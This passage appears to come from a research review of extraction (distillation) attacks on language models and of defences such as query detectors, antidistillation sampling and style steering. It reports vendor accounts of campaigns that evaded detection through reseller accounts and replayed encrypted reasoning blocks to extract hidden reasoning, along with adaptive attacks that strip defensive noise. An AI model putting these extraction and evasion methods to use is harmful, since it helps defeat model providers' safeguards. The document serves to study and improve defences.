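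Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested the MMD detector on 14 pairings of attack queries with ordinary ones. In batches of 1,500 queries, it caught every batch that came entirely from an attacker and raised false alarms on 0.3% of ordinary batches. It caught 59% of batches in which only 5% of the queries came from an attacker. PRADA and SEAT, which were designed for images, failed on text when used unmodified. PRADA flagged 51.6% of ordinary users and 49.0% of attackers, and SEAT flagged 14.3% of ordinary users and 15.0% of attackers.

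In MEA-Bench, where each batch held 50 queries, success depended almost entirely on how the attacker wrote the queries.

| Detector | SeqKD batches caught | QEDKS batches caught | Ordinary batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |

QEDKS's questions stand out because they are generated from templates, while SeqKD's queries come from a pool of mostly real users' messages. The smaller batches may also have hurt the MMD detector, but Liu, Guo and Dong found that it still caught nearly all pure attack traffic in batches of 100. The contrast more likely arose because many attack queries in their test came from different sources than the ordinary traffic, such as Wikipedia text rather than film reviews, so the detector could tell them apart by subject.

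No refinement can solve this problem completely, because any detector that sees only queries will flag attackers and honest customers equally often if their queries follow the same distribution.

The false-alarm rates in MEA-Bench are also very uncertain, because they come from only four ordinary batches. PRADA's 25% rate means it flagged one of the four, and a detector that flagged none could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 53% at 95% confidence. Larger batches give better estimates and make diluted attacks easier to spot, but they delay the alarm. For example, a provider that checked each account every 1,500 queries would miss an attacker who stopped after 1,000.

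The provider also needs a clean record of past traffic. When Liu, Guo and Dong replaced 5% of this record with attack queries, the MMD detector's false-alarm rate rose to 62.7%.

### Testing a model's lineage

The tenth defence in MEA-Bench, DuFFin, examines a suspect model after training and needs no mark. Liu, Zhao and colleagues gave 508 multiple-choice questions to the target, three extracted copies and four control models, and measured how often each of the other models chose the same option as the target. A copy should agree with the target more often than an independently built model does.

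Instead, the copies mostly agreed with the target less often than the controls did. The SeqKD and SODA copies agreed with it on about 25% of questions and the QEDKS copy on 47%, while the controls ranged from 28% to 71%. The copy had the higher agreement in only two of the 12 possible pairings of a copy with a control, which gives an AUC of 0.167, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The choice of controls partly explains this result. The control with 71% agreement was the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, which comes from the same maker and model generation as the target. Another control, the base model from which all the copies started, agreed with the target on 28% of questions. This was slightly more than the SeqKD copy did, which is further evidence that SeqKD had taught the copy very little. Even so, an owner who relied on this test would have wrongly identified one model as a copy and missed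 two actual copies.

### DistillGuard and the cost to customers

MEA-Bench does not measure how a defence affects the service. An earlier comparison, *DistillGuard* (Jiang, March 2026), measured the target's scores under each defence as well as the copy's. The target was Qwen3-14B, and the copy started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The attacker sent 10,000 prompts once each: 3,000 on mathematics, 3,000 on programming and 4,000 general requests.

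Jiang tested nine settings of defences that edit finished answers. Three paraphrased the answers to different degrees, and three replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of them with plausible but wrong ones. Two cut answers off at 512 or 1,024 tokens, and the last removed the reasoning and left only the final answer. The table shows the strongest setting of each kind.

| Defence | Copy's mathematics | Target's own mathematics | Copy's programming |
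|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 78.4% | 91.5% |
| Paraphrasing | 69.4% | 72.2% | 90.2% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 60.0% | 93.9% |
| Cut-off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 68.2% | 93.3% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 12.6% | 93.9% |

Only removing the reasoning seriously harmed the copy, and it harmed the service even more. The target works out a problem as it writes, and the answers that reached customers without that working were right only 12.6% of the time. The copy was two and a half times as accurate as the service. It was also more accurate than the service when 30% of the answers were wrong, because the errors were too inconsistent for the copy to learn. If Xian and colleagues' graph showed mathematical accuracy instead of fidelity, both defences would lie on the wrong side of the 45-degree line.

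Removing the reasoning made the queries useless for mathematics. According to Jiang, the copy performed well below its starting model, so an attacker would be better off discarding the data. Programming was unaffected because a working program contains its own solution. The small gains in the programming column amount to about four of the 164 test problems.

Paraphrasing by the owner failed because it changes the wording but leaves most of the answers correct. For the same reason, paraphrasing did the attacker little harm in MEA-Bench. Jiang suggests that any edit that preserves an answer's meaning will also preserve its value for training, but presents this as an observation from one pair of models rather than a theorem.

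Jiang describes the measured effects as upper bounds on protection, because the attacker was naive. A less naive attacker could test programs or check calculations and discard the wrong answers before training, or, if given only final answers, train the copy to work out its own reasoning towards them. The bounds apply only to this pair of models, which are both from the Qwen family. Jiang notes that the same defences might protect better against a copy built from a model in another family.

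## Tests of defences against attackers who adapt

In most of the tests described so far, the attacker trained on whatever the service returned, including wrong answers and long runs of repeated nonsense. A real attacker can inspect the answers before training on them. In 2026 several groups tested attackers that used simple responses to a defence, and the measured protection usually shrank. Most of these tests concern antidistillation sampling, which makes a language model favour tokens that would harm a copy trained on them.

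### What counts as breaking a defence

Libon and colleagues argue that nobody can say whether a defence works without first specifying the attacker. They do this in three parts:

- The query budget, Q, counts every call, including repeats of the same prompt.
- The data budget, D, is the number of distinct prompts the attacker has.
- The interface profile lists what the attacker can send, how the provider processes the output, and what comes back.

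The test does not limit what attackers do on their own computers, because the provider cannot restrict it. The three parts define the scope of a test, as q and 𝒜 define the scope of a certificate.

Good prompts take work to write, but resending one costs only the price of a query. An attacker may therefore send many more queries than they have prompts. Earlier tests arbitrarily sent each prompt only once, so the number of queries (Q) equalled the number of prompts (D).

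Libon and colleagues reran the original test of antidistillation sampling with the same three models but different attackers. The attackers had 5,231 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, a public collection. The researchers looked mainly at settings where the target still solved at least 70% of problems. They compared each attacker's copy with the one an attacker would get if the owner had instead raised the target's sampling temperature until it was as inaccurate as the defended target. If the attacker's copy is as good as that one, the defence works no better than ordinary random noise.

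### Cleaning up the answers

Libon and colleagues wrote a few mechanical rules to delete repeated nonsense from answers generated with antidistillation sampling. The rules collapse any run of five or more identical characters, drop a line that repeats the one before it, and reduce a repeated phrase of up to six tokens to one occurrence. They require no extra queries or knowledge of the defence.

After the clean-up, the copy was more accurate than before distillation at every setting, even where training on the unedited answers had made it less accurate. Its accuracy rose further when a separate language model marked more meaningless tokens for deletion. That model could only delete, so it could not add its own mathematics to the training data. The copy then lost roughly as much accuracy as the target did, which matches Xian and colleagues' 45-degree line, with accuracy in place of fidelity.

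Other kinds of clean-up were less useful. Deleting tokens to which the attacker's own model assigned low probability gave a worse copy than deleting repetitions alone, and discarding solutions with wrong final answers barely helped.

### Giving useful answers more weight

An attacker can also keep every answer but learn more from some than from others. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, model this as a contest. The owner moves first and releases a defended version of the target. The attacker then decides how much weight each answer gets in training. The value of the game is

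V(ε, ρ) = inf over π_rel, sup over π_eff, of E[v(x, y)].

The score v(x, y) measures how much the copy gains from training on answer y to prompt x. The owner chooses the released model, π_rel, to make the average score low. The attacker chooses the training mix, π_eff, to make it high. Each has a budget:

- ε limits how far the released model can move from the original target, π_ref, so it stands in for utility loss.
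- ρ limits how far the training mix can move from the released model. A fixed attacker, who trains on the answers as they come, has ρ = 0.

Both distances are KL divergences, which average the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. An attacker with a finite budget can drop or emphasise answers but cannot add any that the released model would never give.

For a given score, Allouah and colleagues prove that the attacker's best mix is

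π_eff(y | x) ∝ π_rel(y | x) · e^(ηv(x, y)),

where a larger budget ρ allows a larger η. Suppose the released model gives three kinds of answer equally often, with scores of 2, 0 and −2, and η is 0.5, the value in their experiments.

| Answer | Score v | e^(0.5v) | Share of the training mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear solution | 2 | 2.72 | 66.5% |
| Bare result | 0 | 1.00 | 24.5% |
| Repeated nonsense | −2 | 0.37 | 9.0% |

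The weights raise the average score from 0 to 1.15. They move the training mix about 0.27 nats from the released model, and no other weighting within that distance gives a higher average.

The owner's best response has the same form with the sign reversed: π_rel ∝ π_ref · e^(−λv). If the original target gave the three answers equally often and λ is 0.5, clear solutions fall to 9% of what the service returns and nonsense rises to 66.5%. An attacker who uses the same scores with η = 0.5 cancels this exactly, so each kind of answer again makes up a third of the training mix. The attacker still needs about 3.7 times as many queries to collect a given number of clear solutions, because the service returns them less often.

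The attacker has to estimate the scores. In the experiments, the attacker set aside some problems and computed how the copy's weights should change to do better on them. An answer scored highly if training on it would move the weights in that direction. The attacker recalculated the scores for each small batch during training. Antidistillation sampling uses much the same quantity, computed on the owner's proxy, so Allouah and colleagues interpret that method as approximating the owner's best response.

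### A cheaper defence from the same formula

A different score gives a different defence. Allouah and colleagues also tried the logarithm of the ratio between the target's probability for an answer and the proxy's. A large ratio suggests that the answer shows something the target can do and a smaller model cannot. Putting this score into the owner's formula gives

π_rel ∝ π_ref^(1−γ) · π_proxy^γ.

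The resulting method, Product-of-Experts, multiplies the two models' probabilities, and the service applies it one token at a time. If the target gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the proxy gives them 20% and 80%, the released probabilities are about 40% and 60% with γ = 0.65, the setting in the main test.

Product-of-Experts runs the proxy once per token, whereas antidistillation sampling runs it twice. Generating answers took 1.64 times as long as normal with Product-of-Experts and 2.93 times as long with antidistillation sampling. The Product-of-Experts reasoning was also easier to follow, with more of its answers getting high marks from an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for steps that a reader could check. On a sample of 30 answers, the judge's marks were close to those of a human rater.

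### How much reweighting recovers

Allouah and colleagues used the same three models as Libon and colleagues and about 5,200 GSM8K problems. For each defence, they trained one copy with equal weight on every answer and another with the exponential weights. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Defence | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy, fixed attacker | Copy's accuracy, adaptive attacker |
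|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% |
| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the copy's accuracy by 23 percentage points against the fixed attacker, while lowering the service's own accuracy by five. Against the adaptive attacker, the copy lost only about five points, the same as the service. The adaptive attacker's weights made no difference when there was no defence, so they work by undoing the defence's damage rather than by simply being a better way to train.

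The ranking of the two defences also depends on the attacker. Antidistillation sampling did five points better than Product-of-Experts in the fixed test and two points worse in the adaptive one. Two points is about the size of the variation between runs, so the adaptive test doesn't show which defence protects better, but Product-of-Experts takes much less compute to run.

On MATH, a harder set of problems, the undefended copy reached only 15%. Both defences reduced this to 9% against the fixed attacker and 13% against the adaptive one. These results vary more between runs.

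Allouah and colleagues separately tested a simpler attacker, which discarded every answer that contained characters from an unexpected script or repeated a token more than eight times in a row, and gave the rest equal weight in training. This raised the copy's accuracy by only 2.6 points under antidistillation sampling, and left it 15.7 points below the copy trained on weighted answers. Libon and colleagues' clean-up probably achieved more because it removed only the nonsense from each answer, whereas this filter discarded the whole answer.

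A defence can also damage the service without lowering the target's accuracy. Trace Rewriting reportedly cut a copy's accuracy from 57.7% to 8.6% while slightly raising the target's. Allouah and colleagues examined its published training data for GSM8K and found that rewriting had shortened the median explanation from 240 words to two. These answers contained almost no reasoning, so an attacker learned little from them, but they would also have been of little use to a customer who wanted an explanation.

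### A lower bound without an upper bound

Allouah and colleagues call the accuracy their adaptive attacker recovered a lower bound on what the defences leak. Their attacker did not send extra queries, choose the prompts or edit the answers. An attacker who can do those things can also reweight, so the best attacker must do at least this well. In the notation of the first section, the test raises the known lower bound on F*(q), although it measures accuracy instead of fidelity.

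The theorem about best responses covers every possible weighting, but it limits only the average score. In the example with three answers, it guarantees that an attacker with a budget of 0.27 nats cannot push the average above 1.15. It does not provide the missing upper bound on the copy's accuracy, because no theorem connects the score to accuracy after training. The score in the experiments predicts the effect of one small step, and a full training run takes many steps, each of which changes the scores.

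The game also covers only a narrow class of attackers. An attacker who paraphrases answers may train on text that the released model would never produce, and the KL budget rules this out by definition. A real attacker also doesn't have to keep to any particular ρ. To turn the game into a certificate, someone would have to prove that a low average score implies a poor copy, whatever training method the attacker uses. Allouah and colleagues also prove that the full game has an optimal pair of strategies, but these are optimal only for the assumed score.

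### Asking again

Attackers who can recognise a wrong answer can send the prompt again, much as they can repeat a query to average out random noise. Libon and colleagues let the attacker resend each problem up to twice, using GSM8K's published answers to identify wrong ones. With the total number of queries fixed at 5,231, resending made little difference, because each repeat meant one fewer problem could be asked. With twice as many queries, the copy almost matched the yardstick at the three weakest settings of the defence.

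They also suggest a way to choose a fair query budget. A defence that makes the target less accurate forces honest customers to repeat queries too, so the attacker should get at least as many attempts as a customer would need. This "matched-utility budget" is D multiplied by the average number of queries needed to get a correct answer.

Suppose the defended target solves half the problems with probability 90% and the other half with probability 50%, for an overall accuracy of 70%. A customer needs on average 1.11 attempts for an easy problem and two for a hard one, or 1.56 overall. An attacker allowed the same average would get about 8,100 queries for 5,231 problems. A stronger defence gives the attacker a larger budget. At the stronger settings Libon and colleagues examined, the larger budget let the attacker recover nearly all of the copy's accuracy.

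Some services let customers write the beginning of the model's answer. When Libon and colleagues started every answer with the word "First", the copy gained about five more percentage points. With enough queries, the copy almost reached the yardstick at every setting where the target kept 70% accuracy.

Fixing the first word helps the attacker because it makes the target's later words more predictable, and antidistillation sampling has most effect when the target gives several tokens similar probabilities. In the previous section's example, the defence changed probabilities of 60% and 40% to 36% and 64%, which reversed the order of the two tokens. The same adjustment changes 95% and 5% to about 87% and 13%, so the target will usually still choose the same token. Anthropic has removed the option to fix the first word, starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, while DeepSeek still offered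 it when Libon and colleagues wrote. The same defence could therefore give different protection at the two companies.

### Training the copy further

A company that wants a competitive model would probably follow distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Javaheri and colleagues tested whether antidistillation sampling still protects the target after this step.

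The target model had 1.5 billion parameters and the copy had 0.5 billion, both from the Qwen2.5 family. The defence ran at three levels of "poisoning", which reduced the target's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86% from its normal level. After distillation, each copy went through the same reinforcement learning. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

| Answers used for distillation | After distillation | After reinforcement learning |
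|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 38.0% | 40.6% |
| Low poisoning | 34.9% | 40.8% |
| Mild poisoning | 30.7% | 41.3% |
| High poisoning | 13.1% | 34.3% |
| None (no distillation) | 24.3% | 40.3% |

With mild poisoning, the copy at first scored 7.3 percentage points lower, but further training removed the gap. Only high poisoning had a lasting effect, and at that level the target itself was nearly useless.

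This result is less damaging to the defence than it looks, because reinforcement learning alone, with no queries to the target, reached 40.3% (bottom row). Unpoisoned answers added only 0.3 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance on tests of this size. Neither the poison nor the answers it was meant to protect had a lasting effect here.

Javaheri and colleagues repeated the test with a 3-billion-parameter Llama copy and a 7-billion-parameter target, and the defence worked better. After reinforcement learning, the copy scored 27.9% with unpoisoned answers, 22.3% with low poisoning and 21.4% with mild poisoning. Without any distillation it scored 24.3%, so even low poisoning left the attacker slightly worse off than not querying the target at all. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that this may simply reflect a less accurate target. They also doubt that any provider would accept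 the 10% loss of performance that low poisoning causes.

The two tests together show that reinforcement learning can cancel the defence but does not always do so. Both tests covered only mathematics and copies with at most 3 billion parameters.

In a related experiment, a Llama copy learned from material based on summaries of a target's reasoning, without access to the full text. After distillation, it performed worse than a copy trained on the full reasoning, but after reinforcement learning the two performed essentially the same on the two harder tests. On GSM8K, the easiest of the three, copies built from summaries sometimes did worse.

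Reinforcement learning also raises the accuracy an attacker can reach without querying the defended model. It took the Llama model to 40.7% on GSM8K. In *The Distillation Game*, the fixed attacker's copy, which started from the same model, reached only 34% under antidistillation sampling. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and training problems, but it suggests that an attacker with enough computing power would have little reason to settle for that copy.

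### Corrupting the style of the answers

Two defences from late 2026 are designed to avoid the visible nonsense that makes the output of antidistillation sampling easy to clean up. One, described in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), adds a small trained component to the target model. The component is meant to make answers harder to learn from by shifting probability among likely tokens, and it removes the need to run a proxy model for every token. The attacker in the paper is still a fixed one, who trains a copy on the answers in the standard way.

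Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, change the style of the answers and test the result against attackers who rewrite them. They use four styles:

- The scratchpad style thinks aloud in informal prose.
- The distractor style discusses an unrelated subject before turning to the problem.
- The dead-end style tries a wrong method first and then corrects itself.
- The jargon style replaces ordinary words with obscure technical ones.

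To produce a style, Ngo and Chattopadhyay had the target model answer 200 problems twice, once normally and once in that style. They averaged its activations (the numbers its layers compute while it writes) over each set of answers and took the difference between the two averages. Adding a small multiple of this difference to the activations pushes a new answer towards the style. The service uses a secret key to pick a style for each request, so that an attacker who repeats a prompt cannot rely on seeing a consistent pattern.

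The target had 12 billion parameters and the copies had between 3 and 8 billion. On GSM8K and a second mathematics test, the defence made the copies about 6% to 12% less accurate and had little effect on the target's accuracy. Its effect on the copies was much smaller on multiple-choice questions. The defence also added little time. Answering 20 problems took 236 seconds with it, 200 seconds without a defence and 719 seconds with antidistillation sampling.

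The first adaptive attacker paraphrased the answers with DIPPER, the model that Liu and colleagues used in MEA-Bench. The copies remained less accurate because paraphrasing leaves the digressions and false starts in place. The second attacker undid the protection by having a 14-billion-parameter language model remove irrelevant passages and rewrite the rest plainly, without telling it which styles to expect. After this rewriting, the distractor, dead-end and jargon answers were especially easy to learn from, which Ngo and Chattopadhyay attribute to the extra detail in these long answers.

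An attacker might also tell the target to write plainly. In Ngo and Chattopadhyay's example, such an instruction overrode a style the owner had set through a prompt, but not one set through the activations.

These results are more favourable to the defence than those for antidistillation sampling, where a few mechanical rules recovered much of the lost accuracy. Here the attacker needs a capable language model to rewrite every answer. The model in this test was slightly larger than the target, so the attacker could have asked it to solve the problems directly. The defence might give more protection to a target far more capable than every available model, if weaker models could not rewrite its answers without introducing mistakes. Ngo and Chattopadhyay did not test this, and they describe the defence's robustness against a capable adaptive attacker as limited.

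The defence also relies on a separate detector, because it alters answers only for users the detector has flagged. When Ngo and Chattopadhyay altered half the answers or fewer, the copies were about as accurate as with no defence, and they had to alter at least three quarters to produce a pronounced effect. An attacker who evades detection by sending real users' prompts, as SeqKD mostly did in MEA-Bench, would therefore receive almost entirely unaltered answers.

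## What companies report about extraction from deployed models

Researchers who test a defence know which queries come from the attacker because they send those queries themselves, but a company that sells access to a model has to work this out from its traffic. Since February 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have described their countermeasures and the distillation campaigns against their language models. The companies' figures rest on internal records that outsiders cannot check, but they concern attackers with large budgets who kept changing their methods.

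### Traffic and accounts

On 12 February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts in one campaign to make it write out its full reasoning, which customers normally see only in summary. They seemed to want a model that could reason in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and lowered the risk. Google also mentions defences that can make Gemini's answers less useful for training a copy, as antidistillation does, but reports no measurements of their effect.

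Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave much larger figures. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the companies went through resellers with large networks of accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation queries with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. The three campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, too few to fill one of the 1,500-query batches in the detector tests described earlier.

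Those detectors rely on the text of the queries, but Anthropic also used IP addresses, shared payment methods, synchronised timing and other request metadata, and it compared traffic across accounts. One request for data analysis with full reasoning looks innocent, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest a coordinated campaign. Tests of query detectors may therefore underestimate how well a provider can spot such a campaign.

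By September, Anthropic was accusing seven companies. The figures below come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) and unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026).

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Alleged method |
|---|---|---|---|
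| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | Adding an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | Passing its own customers' requests on to Claude |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | Passing on requests from users of coding tools |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | June and July | over 3.4 million | Using 273 fraudulent accounts, at first to copy hacking skills |
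| Xiaomi | March and April | over 400,000 | Reportedly similar to DeepSeek's |
| SenseTime | – | no figure | Buying records of conversations with Claude |
| MiniMax | – | no figure | Running a network of resold access through a shell company |

Moonshot allegedly sent some requests from users of its chatbot, Kimi, to Claude, presented the answers as Kimi's own and kept the exchanges as training data. In one ten-day period it passed on nearly 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six a day per account. Real customers had written these requests, so they probably looked much like ordinary traffic to any detector that sees only queries. The method also gave Moonshot varied prompts that it would otherwise have had to write or collect.

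These totals count only what Anthropic noticed and judged to be distillation. If its judgements were right, the totals are minimums. They are also a poor guide to trends, because the rise from 16 million exchanges in February to 151 million for Alibaba alone could reflect more extraction, better detection or both.

### Conversations bought from others

Anthropic says SenseTime trained its models partly on Claude transcripts from third-party data vendors, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. This alleged method did not require SenseTime to query Claude itself. A vendor could collect such transcripts from many customers, each of whom had sent an ordinary number of requests.

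Limits on individual accounts can't prevent an attacker from buying transcripts from customers, because the buyer doesn't need an account. Banning the customers who sold them would stop future sales but would not recover the data already sold. A defence that alters answers only for suspicious users, like Ngo and Chattopadhyay's, probably would not alter these transcripts either. A statistical mark in every customer's answers would at least stay in the text after a sale. A query budget would have to count other people's queries as well as the attacker's own to cover purchased transcripts.

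Resellers can also record every prompt and response that passes through their services. MiniMax's alleged shell company sold access to only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

### Anthropic's reported reduction

In October Anthropic reported that early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data distillers harvest by about 90 to 99% (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). This estimate is based on the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract, which is now 10 to 100 times lower than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

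The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company restricts the movement of reasoning data between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract reasoning, and subjects persistent abusers to bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries. Anthropic says the classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. If that rate applies to individual requests, the classifier would block fewer than 1,000 of every million honest ones. Anthropic also says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic.

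A 90% reduction may leave an attacker with plenty of data. If a campaign as large as Alibaba's lost 90% of its yield, the remainder would equal about 15 million exchanges, almost as many as the three February campaigns combined.

Some of the fall may also be due to attackers moving to other services. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) cites anonymous sources who claim that Anthropic's restrictions pushed Chinese labs towards OpenAI, which had looser defences. If so, Anthropic's figure is accurate for its own service but overstates what the attackers lost.

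### Recovering hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models

OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning and shows customers a summary. It still sends the reasoning to the customer's computer as an encrypted block, which the customer's software returns with later requests so that OpenAI does not have to store it. In July 2026 attackers exploited this by copying blocks from one conversation into another and asking the model to transcribe them. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the attackers did not break the encryption or gain direct access to stored conversations.

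On 24 and 25 July OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users that tried to extract its models' reasoning. It then found related activity across more than 15,000 users and says it had stopped the operation by 28 July. The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI did not give a success rate, so the number of requests does not show how much reasoning the attackers obtained.

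OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, gives success rates from an internal test rather than a real campaign. Six attacker models tried to recover hidden reasoning, adapting their attacks to the system's responses. Like outside attackers, they had no access to the target's internals.

| Reasoning the attackers tried to recover | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
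|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) describes the changes behind these results. OpenAI trains the model to recognise and refuse extraction attempts, while classifiers check inputs and outputs, including data the model passes to other tools. OpenAI also ties the newer models' reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If a customer edits an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed, and older models with weaker protection can no longer read it.

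The test is more demanding than most published tests of defences because the attackers adapted. Its results imply a large increase in the attempts needed per success, though not as large as the fall from 54.0% to 0.2% suggests. If each attempt succeeds independently at the average rate, an attacker would have targeted earlier requests on GPT-6 Astra and needed about two attempts per success. On GPT-6.2 Astra, the current request is the easier target, with a success rate of 0.9%, or about 110 attempts per success. The number of attempts therefore rises about 60 times, rather than 270. At 0.9%, the 16,000 requests from those two days in July would yield about 140 pieces of reasoning.

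One attacker may also have succeeded more often than the averages suggest. If all six made the same number of attempts, an average of 0.9% could mean that one succeeded 5.4% of the time and the other five never did. A real attacker would use the best available method. The comparison also changes the model and its safeguards together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

A different extraction method might still succeed after a company fixes the known ones. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*, OpenAI fixed the known ways of replaying encrypted reasoning in August, but an outside security firm later found another leak, which OpenAI closed on 23 October.

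### How much the hidden reasoning adds

OpenAI also studied what an attacker gains from the hidden reasoning. It trained two copies of the same pretrained model on a stronger model's work on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. One copy learned from the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that customers normally see, and the other learned from the exact reasoning. OpenAI then compared them on cybersecurity benchmarks, partly to see whether skills from harmless tasks could carry over to attacks.

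After this first stage, the copy trained on exact reasoning generally did better than the copy trained on summaries. OpenAI then gave both copies a light round of reinforcement learning, according to 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). After that, the copy trained on exact reasoning did better only when both copies could use the largest tested amount of computation to answer, and the copy trained on summaries did better with less computation.

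OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning can limit the transfer of hacking skills. The results support this for attackers who stop after the first stage or can use a lot of computation per answer. For other attackers, the summaries were at least as useful as the reasoning itself, much as Javaheri and colleagues found on the harder mathematics tests.

Hiding reasoning is a different goal from limiting what an attacker can learn from visible answers. The study measures how much exact reasoning adds to summaries and answers, but any attacker can train a copy on the summaries without recovering any hidden reasoning. A success rate of zero in OpenAI's test would therefore not guarantee any limit on a copy's fidelity or task accuracy. ModelGuard, which leaves a classifier's top label unchanged, has the same limitation.

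The traffic figures also do not measure how good the resulting copies are. Anthropic's February post attributes the Chinese companies' progress "in significant part" to extraction, but it does not compare their models with versions trained without Claude's answers. Anthropic later pointed to Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which a US assessment rated as the best openly available model at cybersecurity tasks. The rating does not show how much of the model's ability came from Claude.

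In *How distillation is used today*, the researcher Lambert argues that distillation mattered more before companies scaled up reinforcement learning, because training on another model's outputs then accounted for more of a model's performance. Lambert also notes that strong open-weight models can now serve as teachers, so a company may not need Claude or GPT. F₀, as defined earlier, may therefore be high. Measuring it would require training the same model with and without the extracted data, which only the accused companies could do for their own models.

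### Disputes over the accusations

Moonshot denied in July that it had built its Kimi K3 model by distillation. After three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called the allegations groundless and stigmatising, and urged Washington to stop making them. Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about Anthropic's October claims.

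The public evidence for the accusations varies. Anthropic said in February that data attached to requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people associated with Moonshot, and said it was unclear whether all the operators were working together. The company published no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to share more "for security reasons" (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*). Claims in October that DeepSeek and Moonshot had trained their latest models on GPT-6 Astra's outputs rested largely on anonymous sources.

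Outside researchers looked for evidence of extraction by giving open-weight models the first few words of hidden reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol and comparing how the models continued it. Kimi K3's continuations were strikingly similar to the originals for some prompts, while a DeepSeek model and one from the US company Thinking Machines showed no such similarity to Claude's reasoning. But according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*, the researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". Attribution is even harder when developers train on purchased transcripts, because a model could resemble Claude even if its developer had never queried Claude.

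People also disagree about whether distilling another company's model is wrong. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate and widely used, but objects to competitors using it on Claude without permission. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) describes the alleged conduct as a breach of the American companies' terms of service. Those companies also have a political interest. Anthropic argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China, and OpenAI has backed bills that would tighten such controls. Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg has defended distillation as an important part of how open-source AI works, and warned that restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage.

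## What a certified defence would have to specify and prove

No published defence comes with a proved cap on how faithful a copy can be. An invented example shows what such a certificate would have to contain. Suppose a company sells a classifier that sorts photographs of welds into ten kinds of defect and gets 95% of them right. Its certificate might have these terms:

- With at least 99% probability, the copy gives the same label as the unperturbed model on no more than 85% of photographs drawn at random from customers' requests.
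- The attacker starts with at most 5,000 labelled photographs of welds, plus any public models and unlabelled photographs.
- The attacker gets at most 200,000 answers, over all accounts.
- The proof relies either on a limit to the information in each answer or on an assumption that some computation is too hard.
- At most 2% of the labels that customers receive differ from the unperturbed model's.
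- An outside auditor can check that the running service meets these conditions.

### The measure and the inputs

A copy with 85% fidelity to this target can be at most 90% accurate, by the arithmetic in the first section. If a 90% accurate copy would still take the company's customers, the 85% cap on fidelity is too high.

The bound depends on the mix of photographs, and one proved for mostly shipyards may not hold for mostly pipelines. If a large pipeline operator signs up, the company has to prove the bound again. It could instead prove at the start that the bound holds for a stated range of mixes. The owner of a language model must also define agreement, since two correct answers may have few words in common.

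### What the attacker already has

The company cannot enforce the limit of 5,000 labelled photographs. A manufacturer may have ten times as many, or someone may publish a large collection after the company issues the certificate.

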